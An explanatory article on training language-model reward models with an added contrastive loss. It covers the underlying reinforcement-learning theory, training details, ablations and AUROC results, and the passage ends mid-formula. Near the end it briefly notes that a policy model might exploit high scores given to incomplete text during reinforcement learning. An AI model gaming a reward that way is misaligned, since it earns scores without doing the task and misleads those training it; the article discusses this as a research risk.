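# Goal-Conditioned Contrastive Training of Language Reward Models

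## Reward models and the idea borrowed from goal-reaching robots

Goal-conditioned contrastive training is a way of training reward models, which are language models that give an answer a numerical score. Nath, Slack and colleagues at Scale AI proposed it in July 2024 in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*. The method adds a second loss to the usual training loss. This second loss makes the model's internal vectors at earlier and later points of a good answer more alike and pushes them away from those of a bad answer, so that the vector at any point in an unfinished answer gives some indication of how the answer will turn out.

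Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training a language model to do what people want. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers train a reward model to reproduce those choices, then train a second language model, the policy, to write answers that score highly. Faults in the reward model therefore carry over to the policy.

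### How a reward model produces a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The model's output layer normally uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. To make a reward model, engineers add a small component called a head, which turns a hidden state into a single number.

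Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the default design, which passes the hidden state at the answer's last token through a linear layer. This layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products to give the score. Nath and colleagues used either a linear layer or a small multi-layer network. The last token is the natural place to read the score because each hidden state in these models depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the final one depends on the whole answer.

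The training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred completion (the better answer) and a dispreferred completion (the worse one). The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Each item i has a hidden strength p(i), and a judge picks i over j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is an unbounded score, turns this into σ(r(i) − r(j)). Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice people actually made:

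loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(dispreferred))

Suppose the preferred completion scores 2 and the dispreferred one scores 1. The difference is 1, the model's probability for the human choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference. Lambert calls reward models trained this way the most common kind.

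Each comparison supplies two scores to the loss, one computed at the end of each answer. The loss sets no target for the hidden states at earlier tokens. Training still changes those states, because the final hidden state depends on them, but only in ways that improve the final score. A ten-line solution is labeled "dispreferred" whether it goes wrong on line three or line ten, and the data doesn't mark the faulty line. As Lambert points out, pairing correct with incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem still produces an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one score per answer.

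### Why a score for unfinished answers is useful

In a long chain of reasoning, one mistake can ruin everything after it. Scale AI argues in its summary of the work that if feedback comes only on finished output, mistakes are found too late to correct. A score at intermediate tokens would let a system abandon a failing answer or try a different continuation. It would also help in reinforcement learning, where a single reward at the end gives the policy little information about which of several hundred tokens earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Copying the final label onto every step does not solve it, because every step then gets equal credit whether or not it caused the outcome, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues.

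Checking only the final answer can also mislead, because it accepts solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

The direct remedy is to have people mark each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI for competition-style mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their labellers rated every step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing a training set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. That is roughly eleven judgements per solution, whereas a pairwise comparison needs one judgement for two whole answers. Repeating the collection under different conditions was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human labellers for their controlled comparisons. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes step labelling as prohibitively expensive at scale for work that needs experts.

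Whether step labels are worth the money has depended on the task. Lightman and colleagues found them clearly better than final-answer labels on hard problems, but an earlier comparison by Uesato and others found little difference in final performance on grade-school mathematics.

*LeanPRM* (2026) lists several cheaper substitutes that derive step labels from outcomes. One of them, Math-Shepherd, has a language model continue a solution many times from a given step and rates the step by how often the continuations end correctly, which replaces human labour with computation. Another option is the outcome reward model, which predicts at every token whether the final answer will be correct. Lambert notes that its training signal can be noisy because every token carries the label of the whole answer. Nath and colleagues wanted a signal at every token from preference pairs, without extra labels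 or sampling, and they borrowed a method from robotics to get it.

### Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected after taking it, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (a number below 1) for every step of delay. An agent with accurate Q-values can take the action with the highest one without further planning.

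Many tasks give a reward only on success, so an agent that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a way around this with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary algorithm would record a failure and learn almost nothing. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to send the puck where it went.

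Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning uses such examples by treating the goal as an input. The Q-value then depends on a state, an action and a goal, and one set of experience can teach the agent about many goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues stored each attempt twice, once with the intended goal and once relabelled with the state the agent actually reached as the goal. In a toy task, the agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and adding relabelled goals raised this to 50. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects, and ran the learned policies on a physical arm.

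### Learning Q-values by telling real futures from random ones

That work still used the relabelled attempts to train a conventional algorithm with rewards. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed rewards from training in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They used contrastive learning, which makes the vectors of matching items similar and those of mismatched items dissimilar, and proved that the resulting similarity corresponds to a Q-value.

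The hockey example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a guesser sees one moment from a large collection of recorded games, including where the puck is and what shot the player makes. The guesser then sees two more puck positions, one from slightly later in the same game and one from a random moment in a random game, and has to pick the one that followed the shot. Doing this well requires knowing where such a shot tends to lead. A position is strong evidence if it is common after this shot and rare otherwise, but it is no evidence if it is equally common after any shot. A good guesser's confidence therefore measures how much the shot raises the chance of that position.

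In the formal version, one neural network turns a state and action into a vector, and a second turns a possible future state into another. The critic, f, is the inner product of the two vectors, a number that is large when they point the same way. Training uses two kinds of pair:

- A positive pair joins a state and action to a future state of the same trajectory. The algorithm picks how many steps to look ahead at random, with near futures likelier than distant ones. With γ = 0.9 the average is ten steps.
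- A negative pair joins the same state and action to a state drawn at random from all the recorded data.

The training objective, which the algorithm maximises, is

log σ(f(state, action, true future)) + log(1 − σ(f(state, action, random state)))

This is the objective of a classifier that labels pairs as real or random, with σ(f) as its probability of "real". The best possible classifier follows from Bayes' rule. Write p(goal | state, action) for the chance of drawing the goal as a true future, and p(goal) for the chance of drawing it at random. When both kinds of pair are equally common, the correct probability of "real" is

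p(goal | state, action) / (p(goal | state, action) + p(goal))

Setting this equal to σ(f) and solving for f gives the best critic:

f = log [ p(goal | state, action) / p(goal) ]

Suppose the puck is in the net in 6% of all recorded states, but in 30% of the futures that follow a certain shot. The correct probability of "real" is then 0.30 / 0.36, or about 0.83, and the critic's value for the shot is log 5, about 1.61. If a backward pass leads to the net in 3% of its futures, the critic's value for the pass is log 0.5, about −0.69. The critic ranks the shot above the pass even though nobody defined a reward for scoring.

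The link to Q-values rests on one definition. Eysenbach and colleagues set the reward at each step to (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal. Adding up these rewards with the usual discounting gives exactly p(goal | state, action), because the random look-ahead weights future steps in the same proportions as the discount does. So the Q-value is that probability, and their Lemma 4.1 follows:

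f = log Q(state, action, goal) − log p(goal)

The last term is the same for every action, so for a fixed goal, the action with the highest critic value also has the highest Q-value. Critic values cannot be compared this way across goals, because the last term differs between a rare goal and a common one.

The lemma holds only under conditions that matter for any attempt to apply it to text. The critic must be perfectly trained, and the negatives must come at random from the whole pool of states. The resulting Q-value is for the average behaviour in the recorded data, which may be far from the best possible behaviour. The lemma also covers only rewards for reaching a goal state, and Eysenbach and colleagues left other kinds of reward as an open problem. Their experiments used simulated mazes and simulated robot arms that reached for and moved objects.

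Robotics researchers have since extended the approach. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used it to train networks up to 1,024 layers deep. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PRTS*, made the goal a written instruction and used the contrastive objective to pretrain a robot model. They tested the model on 14 real-world manipulation tasks.

In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the whole answer. A token's hidden state can represent both the state and the action because it depends on that token and everything before it. Nath and colleagues use the term Q-value for the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and a goal state, a vector that represents the desired outcome. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from −1 for opposite directions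 to 1 for the same direction.

### AUROC and majority voting

Experiments on this method repeatedly use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine learning course, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

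If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Calculating it doesn't require a cut-off between "good" and "bad" scores. The two answers in a pair can also come from different problems, whereas the pairwise preference loss only compares answers to the same problem.

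Majority voting can improve a language model's answers without a reward model. The model answers the same problem many times, with some randomness, and the most common final answer is chosen. If seven attempts end in 14, 12, 14, 9, 14, 12 and 20, the result is 14, with three votes out of seven. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They argue that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The vote fails when many attempts share the same mistake. It also requires final answers that a program can match, so it suits arithmetic much better than open-ended writing.

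## Training the reward model with the added loss

Nath and colleagues trained one network on the usual preference loss and a contrastive loss at the same time. They call the resulting contrastive reward model the Q-Function reward model. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model from the same starting point on the preference loss alone.

### One training step

A step begins with a prompt, its preferred completion and its dispreferred completion. The model processes both completions, as the preference loss requires anyway, and computes a last-layer hidden state at every token. The training code then picks two pairs of tokens at random:

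- The positive pair is two tokens of the preferred completion, at positions i and j, with i before j. The hidden state at i is the source state, from which progress is judged, and the one at j is the goal state.
- The negative pair is any token of the preferred completion, as the source state, and any token of the dispreferred completion, as the goal state.

The two source tokens are independent draws, so they usually differ. The code computes the cosine similarity of each pair and passes it through the sigmoid function σ, which gives a probability that the pair is a positive one. The contrastive loss is

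contrastive loss = −log σ(positive similarity) − log(1 − σ(negative similarity))

averaged over the batch. It falls when the two states from the good answer become more alike, and when the good and bad answers' states become less alike. The total is

total loss = preference loss + λ × contrastive loss

where the weight λ is 0.5.

The paper's printed formula for the contrastive loss omits the minus signs, which leaves it in the form that Eysenbach and colleagues maximise. The paper then adds this quantity to a preference loss that training minimises. Minimising the sum as printed would push the tokens of a good answer apart and pull good and bad answers together. The paper's description of the method makes it clear that the intended effect is the opposite, so the contrastive term must be added with its sign reversed.

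Suppose the positive pair has a similarity of 0.6 and the negative pair 0.2. The positive pair contributes −log σ(0.6), or about 0.44, and the negative pair contributes −log(1 − σ(0.2)), or about 0.80, so the contrastive loss is about 1.24. If the preferred completion scores 1.2 and the dispreferred one 0.4, the preference loss is −log σ(0.8), or about 0.37. The total is 0.37 + 0.5 × 1.24, or about 0.99. If an update moved the negative pair's similarity from 0.2 to −0.2 and changed nothing else, the total would fall to about 0.89.

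The two losses interact because they share the hidden states. The head computes the final score from the last token's hidden state, which is one of the vectors the contrastive loss changes. Nath and colleagues expected the contrastive loss to improve these scores and to provide a usable signal at earlier tokens.

### Data and settings

The main experiments use mathematics, where a program can decide which of two answers is better by checking the final result. The data comes from OpenMathInstruct-1, a collection of 1.8 million solutions that the language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote for the training problems of two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). Nath and colleagues paired solutions that reached the right result with solutions to the same problem that did not, using no solution twice. This gave 257,584 pairs over 12,518 problems. The solution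 with the right final result counts as "preferred", even if its reasoning is wrong.

They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, already fine-tuned to solve such problems by writing Python code. Its hidden states have 4,096 entries. They trained it for one pass through the pairs in batches of 64, roughly 4,000 updates, which took six to seven hours on eight GPUs. They used the same settings for the standard reward model.

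Nath and colleagues list a single random seed for these runs, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. They tried λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and kept 0.5 because the training loss and training scores were most stable there. They do not report test results for the other two values.

With one pass over the data and no repeated solutions, the contrastive loss uses at most three tokens from each preferred completion and one from each dispreferred completion. It never uses most of the tokens in a solution of a few hundred, so any signal at those tokens depends on the model generalising from the few that were sampled.

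For ordinary conversation, Nath and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, which has 169,352 pairs of chatbot replies. The weight was again 0.5, but the learning rate was about eleven times higher. These training runs took 13 to 14 hours.

### How the training departs from the Q-value theory

Scale AI describes the result as a Q-function that estimates the future reward of partly written text. Nath and colleagues write that the hidden states "approximate a Q-function", citing a lemma by Eysenbach and colleagues. But that lemma assumes a critic with unlimited range, negatives drawn from all recorded states, and future states drawn with a discount. Nath and colleagues changed all three conditions and did not work out the consequences. The calculations below are not in their paper, but they follow from its formulas.

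A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so σ of it lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. The contrastive loss therefore can't fall below about 0.63 (0.31 + 0.31), even if every positive pair points the same way and every negative pair points in opposite ways.

In the theory, the critic's value is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the goal after this action divided by its probability in general. A value between −1 and 1 allows only ratios between 0.37 and 2.72. The hockey shot that made a goal five times as likely had a value of 1.61, which is above the maximum. A bounded critic can at best output 1 for that shot and every other action with a ratio above 2.72, so it can't rank them against each other.

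The bound also means that easy pairs keep competing with difficult ones for influence on the model's updates throughout training. With an unbounded critic, the gradient on a pair's score approaches zero once the pair is clearly classified. With a cosine, the gradient's magnitude is still 0.27 for a perfectly aligned positive pair, compared with a maximum of 0.73 for the worst possible one.

A learned scale removes this limit. *PRTS*, a robot model from Zhang and colleagues (April 2026), also fixes the length of its vectors, but it scales their similarity by a temperature, a number it learns along with its other weights. With a scale factor of 10, the values would run from −10 to 10 and could represent ratios up to about 22,000.

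PRTS also stays closer to the theory in other ways. Each training example has roughly 2,000 negatives instead of one. In place of the discount, steps near the end of a demonstration get more weight, with a factor of 0.995 for each remaining step. Zhang and colleagues proved that the optimal similarity is then the logarithm of the Q-value plus a constant for each instruction, assuming that the demonstrations come from a deterministic expert. They also blocked the vector for the robot's state and action from reading the instruction, so that the similarity could not come from copied text. Nath and colleagues do not block this kind of access. Every hidden state already depends on the prompt, and the goal state of a positive pair depends on all the text up to the source token.

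Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of PRTS without the contrastive loss. On a simulated benchmark that changes conditions such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position, the loss raised the success rate from 76.5% to 81.4%. On the unaltered tasks, which left little room for improvement, the success rate rose from 97.8% to 98.4%. These results support the objective as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the temperature.

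The choice of negatives determines what a critic learns. As Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, put it for contrastive reinforcement learning in general, training recovers the logarithm of a ratio between the distribution of the positives and that of the negatives. In the scheme of Nath and colleagues, the positives are later states of a good answer and the negatives are states of a bad answer to the same prompt. Ignoring the bound, and any difference in how often each source token is drawn, the ideal critic for a given prompt is

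f = log [ p(goal | source, preferred) / p(goal | dispreferred) ]

This splits into two terms:

f = log [ p(goal | source, preferred) / p(goal | preferred) ] + log [ p(goal | preferred) / p(goal | dispreferred) ]

The left-hand term measures how much the source raises the chance of the goal, which is the quantity in the lemma restricted to good answers. The right-hand term measures how much more typical the goal is of good text than of bad text, and does not involve the source. A critic can reduce the loss by learning the right-hand term alone.

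That quality term still partly reflects how likely a solution is to turn out right. Suppose several solutions to a problem open with the same three lines. Their hidden states are identical up to that point, regardless of what follows. If four in five of these solutions are right, the shared states appear four times as often among preferred completions as among dispreferred ones, and the term is log 4, or 1.39. A good opening therefore has a higher value than a poor one. The signal has the same noise as an outcome reward model's, because the correct early lines of a wrong solution count as bad text.

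Source states never come from bad answers during training, but the trained model must evaluate bad answers token by token. It can do so because one network produces both the source and goal vectors, and cosine similarity is symmetric. If training moves a faulty token's state away from good text when the token is a goal, the state is equally far away when the token is a source. This would not follow with the separate source and goal networks that Eysenbach and colleagues used. A drawback of the symmetry is that the similarity from token 20 to token 80 equals the similarity from token 80 to token 20, even though text is written only forwards.

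Training mostly ignores how far ahead the goal is, because once the source token is fixed, every later token of the answer is equally likely to be the goal. A state 200 tokens ahead therefore counts as much as the next one. Together, these differences make the paper's "Q-value" closer to a measure of whether the text so far looks like good answers than to the probability of reaching a particular state.

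### Which tokens to pair

Nath and colleagues compared their sampling scheme with four alternatives. The first takes goal states from arbitrary completions, which may answer a different prompt. The second averages the positive and negative goal states separately across the training batch and compares each source state with both averages. The last two sample only from the last tenth of each completion, either for goal states alone or for both source and goal states, on the reasoning that late tokens carry more information about the whole answer.

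The table gives the AUROC of each model's scores. The last column is a simple average over five out-of-distribution test sets, whose problems were not used to create the training data.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Mean of five out-of-distribution sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
| Contrastive loss, final scheme | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Goal states from arbitrary completions | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 |
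| Goal states averaged over the batch | 0.835 | 0.707 | 0.818 |
| Late goal states | 0.841 | 0.696 | 0.789 |
| Late source and goal states | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.828 |

Drawing goals from arbitrary completions removed almost all the benefit. On MATH, AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.626, close to the standard reward model's 0.618. On four of the five out-of-distribution sets, the model did worse than one trained without the contrastive loss. The exception was svamp, a set of simple word problems.

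Late goal states worked nearly as well as the final scheme on GSM8K and MATH but not on other datasets. On mawps, another set of word problems, they gave an AUROC of 0.729, against 0.819 for the final scheme and 0.775 for the standard model. When the source states also came from the end, most of the gain on MATH disappeared, but the out-of-distribution average stayed close to that of the final scheme. Nath and colleagues do not explain why the pattern reversed.

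The researchers chose the final scheme using these same test results, with one seed, so gaps of one or two hundredths mean little. The drop with arbitrary completions is several times larger, but it is harder to interpret because the paper describes this variant in two ways. In one passage, only the negative goals come from arbitrary completions. In another, the positive goals are random too. If both were random, nothing would systematically distinguish positive from negative pairs, and a poor result would be expected. The explanation that follows assumes that only the negatives changed.

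### Why easy negatives teach topic

Suppose the source token comes from a correct solution to a problem about the price of donuts. If the negative goal comes from a solution about a hiking trail, the model can tell it from a positive goal by subject alone, without any arithmetic. If it comes from a wrong solution to the donut problem, both goals have the same subject, and the model must use some other difference, such as a line that multiplies the price per dozen by twelve. Researchers call such close mismatches hard negatives, and Nath and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard negatives also helped.

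A rough calculation shows that topic far outweighs correctness in the easy case. With 12,518 equally common problems, a source from the donut problem raises the chance that the goal is also about donuts from 1 in 12,518 to certainty, a ratio whose natural logarithm is 9.4. If half of all solutions are right, knowing that the goal belongs to a right one adds at most a factor of two, or a logarithm of 0.69. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so the topic alone is more than enough to use up its whole range.

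The lemma also calls for negatives drawn at random from all the data. Yet the variant that came closest to this had the lowest AUROC of the models trained with a contrastive loss in all three columns of the table. In a robot's workspace, a random state is usually another position of the same arm and objects, so telling it apart takes some knowledge of movement, but in a collection of mathematics problems, a random state usually belongs to a different problem.

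*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares in a maze whose walls differ in every level. A network trained on positive pairs from the same playthrough and negative pairs from different ones classified the pairs with nearly 100% accuracy, but distances between its vectors corresponded poorly to the number of moves between positions. The network had learned to recognise the walls, and the positions from each maze formed a separate, tight cluster.

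Their remedy was to take two pairs from each playthrough into the same batch. Some negatives then come from the same maze at a different moment, and the walls no longer help. They explain the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be a position, X₊ a later position and C the fixed context, here the walls. If all negatives share the context, training maximises a lower bound on

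I(X; X₊ | C) = I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C)

The equation holds when a position already shows the whole context, as a Sokoban board does. The ordinary contrastive objective targets I(X; X₊), which includes the information the two positions share because of the walls. The subtraction removes that information. With the new vectors, a program that always moved to the neighbouring position closest to the goal solved every Rubik's Cube in the test without search, though it needed about 400 moves on average. The same program failed on many Sokoban levels, probably because a wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck.

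In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the walls. Nath and colleagues use wrong answers to the same prompt as negatives, so the topic doesn't distinguish them from the right answers. But each negative is a moment from a different answer, whereas Ziarko and colleagues use another moment from the same playthrough. The text scheme therefore mainly contrasts good with bad, and only weakly contrasts near with far. Half of the loss in PRTS has a similar limit because its negatives are the instructions for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this half mostly teaches the model which task is under way, and little about how close the task is to completion.

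Even when the prompt is the same, a model could in principle take another shortcut and reduce the loss by recognising that two tokens belong to the same answer, whether or not the answer is right. The two tokens of a positive pair share all the text up to the source, including variable names and layout, whereas those of a negative pair come from different answers. Ziarko and colleagues found a similar shortcut with the Rubik's Cube. Each move leaves much of the cube unchanged, and counting the differences between two well-shuffled cubes identified pairs with 90% accuracy. An answer changes even more slowly, since each new token leaves all the earlier text in place.

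Giving every answer its own unrelated direction would lower the contrastive loss only to 1.01, because positive pairs would have a similarity of 1 and negative pairs about 0. To reach the minimum of 0.63, the model must point good and bad answers in opposite directions, which requires telling them apart. The batch-averaged variant is evidence that it does so. An average over many answers contains little information about any one answer or problem, yet this variant reached 0.707 on MATH, practically the same as the final scheme. Most of the gain on MATH seems to come from separating good text from bad, and little from matching a source to its own future.

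## Testing whether the reward model scores answers better

Nath and colleagues compared the contrastive reward model with the standard one on finished mathematics answers, sets of 50 answers to the same problem, unfinished answers and chatbot replies. The contrastive model did better on all four, though by very different margins.

### Finished mathematics answers

Both reward models started from the same base model. That base model wrote one answer to each problem by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and both reward models then scored these answers. GSM8K and MATH count as in-distribution because the training pairs came from their training problems, although the test problems were new. The other five sets are out-of-distribution. The table gives the AUROC on each set.

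| Test set | Standard | Contrastive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.047 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.090 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.029 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.013 |
| Asdiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| mawps | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.044 |
| svamp | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.080 |

The average gain on the out-of-distribution sets is about 0.04, and svamp accounts for two fifths of it. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. Algebra222 has only 222 problems, and the base model solved about two thirds of them, so an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.025, which is about the size of the gain there. MATH has 5,000 test problems and a standard error of about 0.008, so chance in the choice of problems cannot explain a gain of 0.09.

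Part of the gain may have little to do with finding mistakes. Each problem supplies one answer, so AUROC always compares a correct answer to one problem with an incorrect answer to another. The preference loss doesn't put scores for different problems on a common scale, but the contrastive loss sets fixed targets, with good states similar to each other and opposed to bad ones. If the model uses the same direction for "good" in every problem, its scores become easier to compare across problems. A reward model can also raise its AUROC by giving low scores to answers to difficult problems, where the base model fails more often.

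### Choosing among 50 answers

A ranking test avoids this difficulty by comparing answers to the same problem. Nath and colleagues took 50 sampled answers to each GSM8K and MATH problem, kept those with the highest scores and held a majority vote among them. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Answers kept | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, contrastive | MATH, standard | MATH, contrastive |
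|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 56.0 | 59.5 |
| 25 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| All 50 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

On MATH, picking one of the sampled answers at random would give a correct answer 40.2% of the time. The answer the standard model scored highest was correct 43.8% of the time, so sampling 50 answers and scoring them with that model gained almost nothing over a single greedy answer (43.6%). The answer the contrastive model scored highest was correct 51.7% of the time, which is clear evidence that it judges competing answers to the same problem better than the standard model does.

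Even so, the answer the contrastive model scored highest was right less often than a majority vote, which needs no reward model. The contrastive model was most useful in combination with voting. A vote among the five answers it scored highest solved 59.7% of MATH problems, about four points more than a vote among all 50. On GSM8K the differences were smaller, and the standard model was slightly ahead in votes among the top 25 answers.

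### Unfinished answers

The contrastive loss was meant to make scores useful before an answer is complete. To test this, Nath and colleagues cut off the answers at each tenth of their length and measured how well the score of each opening part predicted whether the final result would be right. They averaged the AUROC over the 50 sets of sampled answers for GSM8K and MATH, and used the greedy answers for the other five datasets.

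Both models' AUROC tended to rise as more of the answer became visible. The contrastive model's AUROC had fewer sharp drops and was higher at most points. This fits how the models were trained. Neither model's head was trained on tokens in the middle of an answer, but the contrastive loss pulls the middle states of a good answer towards its later ones, so a head trained on final tokens is more likely to give sensible scores earlier in the answer.

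The test has two limits. After a tenth of an answer, there is little reasoning to judge but the whole problem is visible, so an early score can again reflect the problem's difficulty. The test also can't show whether the score falls at the step where the mistake occurs, because that requires labels for individual steps and the test checks predictions only against the final result.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) evaluates this more directly. It rates a step by how it changes the model's probability of the right final answer, compared with plausible wrong ones. Its AUROC for separating good from bad steps was 0.765, against 0.759 for ratings based on sampled continuations. Leaving out the wrong answers made the ratings much worse at separating good from bad steps. Close mismatches are similarly important in training the contrastive reward model.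 The AUROC values are not comparable with those of Nath and colleagues, because they predicted final results.

### Chatbot replies

For ordinary conversation, accuracy was the share of Helpful-Harmless pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred reply higher. With Llama 3 8B, it rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. The model ranked nearly 200 more of the roughly 8,550 test pairs correctly, which is too large a gain to explain by the choice of pairs alone.

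However, the baseline may have been weak. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also trained a standard Llama 3 8B reward model on Anthropic's data, and it reached 73.4% on the helpfulness pairs and 70.3% on the harmlessness pairs. This is only a rough check because their starting model, training settings and possibly test pairs were different, but it suggests that better-tuned ordinary training could produce as large a gain as the contrastive loss did.

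### How much the Q-value adds to the score

A contrastive reward model gives each token a reward score from the head and a Q-value, which compares the token's hidden state with a goal state. In the mathematics experiments, the goal state was the average final hidden state of all the preferred completions in the training data.

Nath and colleagues measured how closely the two numbers agree on partial answers to GSM8K problems, using both the usual linear head and one with three additional layers.

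| Share of answer visible | Correlation, linear head | Correlation, deeper head |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.983 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.986 | 0.908 |
| 60% | 0.988 | 0.921 |
| 80% | 0.988 | 0.915 |

With a linear head, the two are almost the same measurement. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one number that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, here about 97%. The formulas make this unsurprising. Writing h for the hidden state, g for the goal state, and w and b for the head's learned weights and constant, they are

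score = w · h + b

Q-value = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

Both are weighted sums of the same 4,096 entries, apart from the division by the length of h. They would agree if w and g pointed the same way. They would also agree if the hidden states differed mainly along one line, since almost any weighted sum would then track the position along that line. The contrastive loss favours this arrangement because it is lowest when good and bad answers point in opposite directions.

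The linear head's score at each token therefore already contains nearly all the information in the Q-value, so the Q-value is not an independent check on an answer. The high correlation between them doesn't mean either is accurate, since both can be wrong for the same answer.

The deeper head weakens the connection, leaving between 15% and 24% of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation may be useful information and some may be noise. The deeper head also lowered the AUROC on five of the seven test sets, most of all on mawps, where it fell from 0.819 to 0.780. The AUROC was unchanged on svamp and rose from 0.854 to 0.871 on Asdiv. The model with the deeper head still beat the standard model on every set, but by 0.005 or less on GSM-Hard and mawps.

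A full hidden state may contain more information than either number computed from it. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) makes the same observation about ordinary reward models, which compress a much richer vector into a single score. During reinforcement learning, it uses the hidden states to refine the estimate of how much better an answer is than expected.

Because the reward score is closely linked to the Q-value, unfinished text could score well. A Q-value is high when text resembles good answers, whether or not the text is complete. For example, a solution that correctly works out the cost of the donuts and the cupcakes, but stops before adding them up, could get a high score without answering the question. Nath and colleagues point out that this is a problem for tasks such as creative writing, where an incomplete piece should get a low score. A policy might also learn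 to exploit this during reinforcement learning, a risk they examined in a longer training run.

### How strong the evidence is

Each main comparison uses one training run per model. Nath and colleagues describe all their results as statistically significant, but for the reward models, this significance accounts only for variation between test items or sampled answers.

Their other experiments partly fill this gap. Five contrastive models beat the standard model on both GSM8K and MATH: the main model, the one with the deeper head, and the three sampling variants that used the same preferred and dispreferred answers. A lucky contrastive run therefore probably doesn't explain the in-distribution gains. An unlucky standard run could still explain them, because all five comparisons use the same one. The out-of-distribution gains are less certain, because one of the five models scored below the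 standard model's average there.

The choice of baseline is a larger weakness. The experiments show that adding the contrastive loss was better than adding nothing, but not that it was better than adding a different loss, such as one that trains the head to score randomly chosen partial answers. The researchers also didn't report results on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, which would have allowed a rough comparison with other reward models.

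A good RewardBench score would not have been conclusive either. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor, found that benchmark accuracy strongly predicted how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depended on the training setup. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that benchmark accuracy was not always reliable even for picking answers, since retraining reward models on checked outputs of the policy improved their choice of image captions but lowered their benchmark accuracy. It recommends testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will be used with. The ranking test on 50 answers comes close to this, which makes it the most persuasive of the results on mathematics. It is also fairly demanding, because the reward models had learned from Mixtral's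 solutions and had to judge another model's.

### Keeping the ability to write text

Other researchers have changed reward models' hidden states in different ways. A month before the contrastive method appeared, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They were concerned that training a new head from random weights can damage useful features the language model already has.

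GRM keeps the original output layer that predicts the next token, alongside the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimises

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

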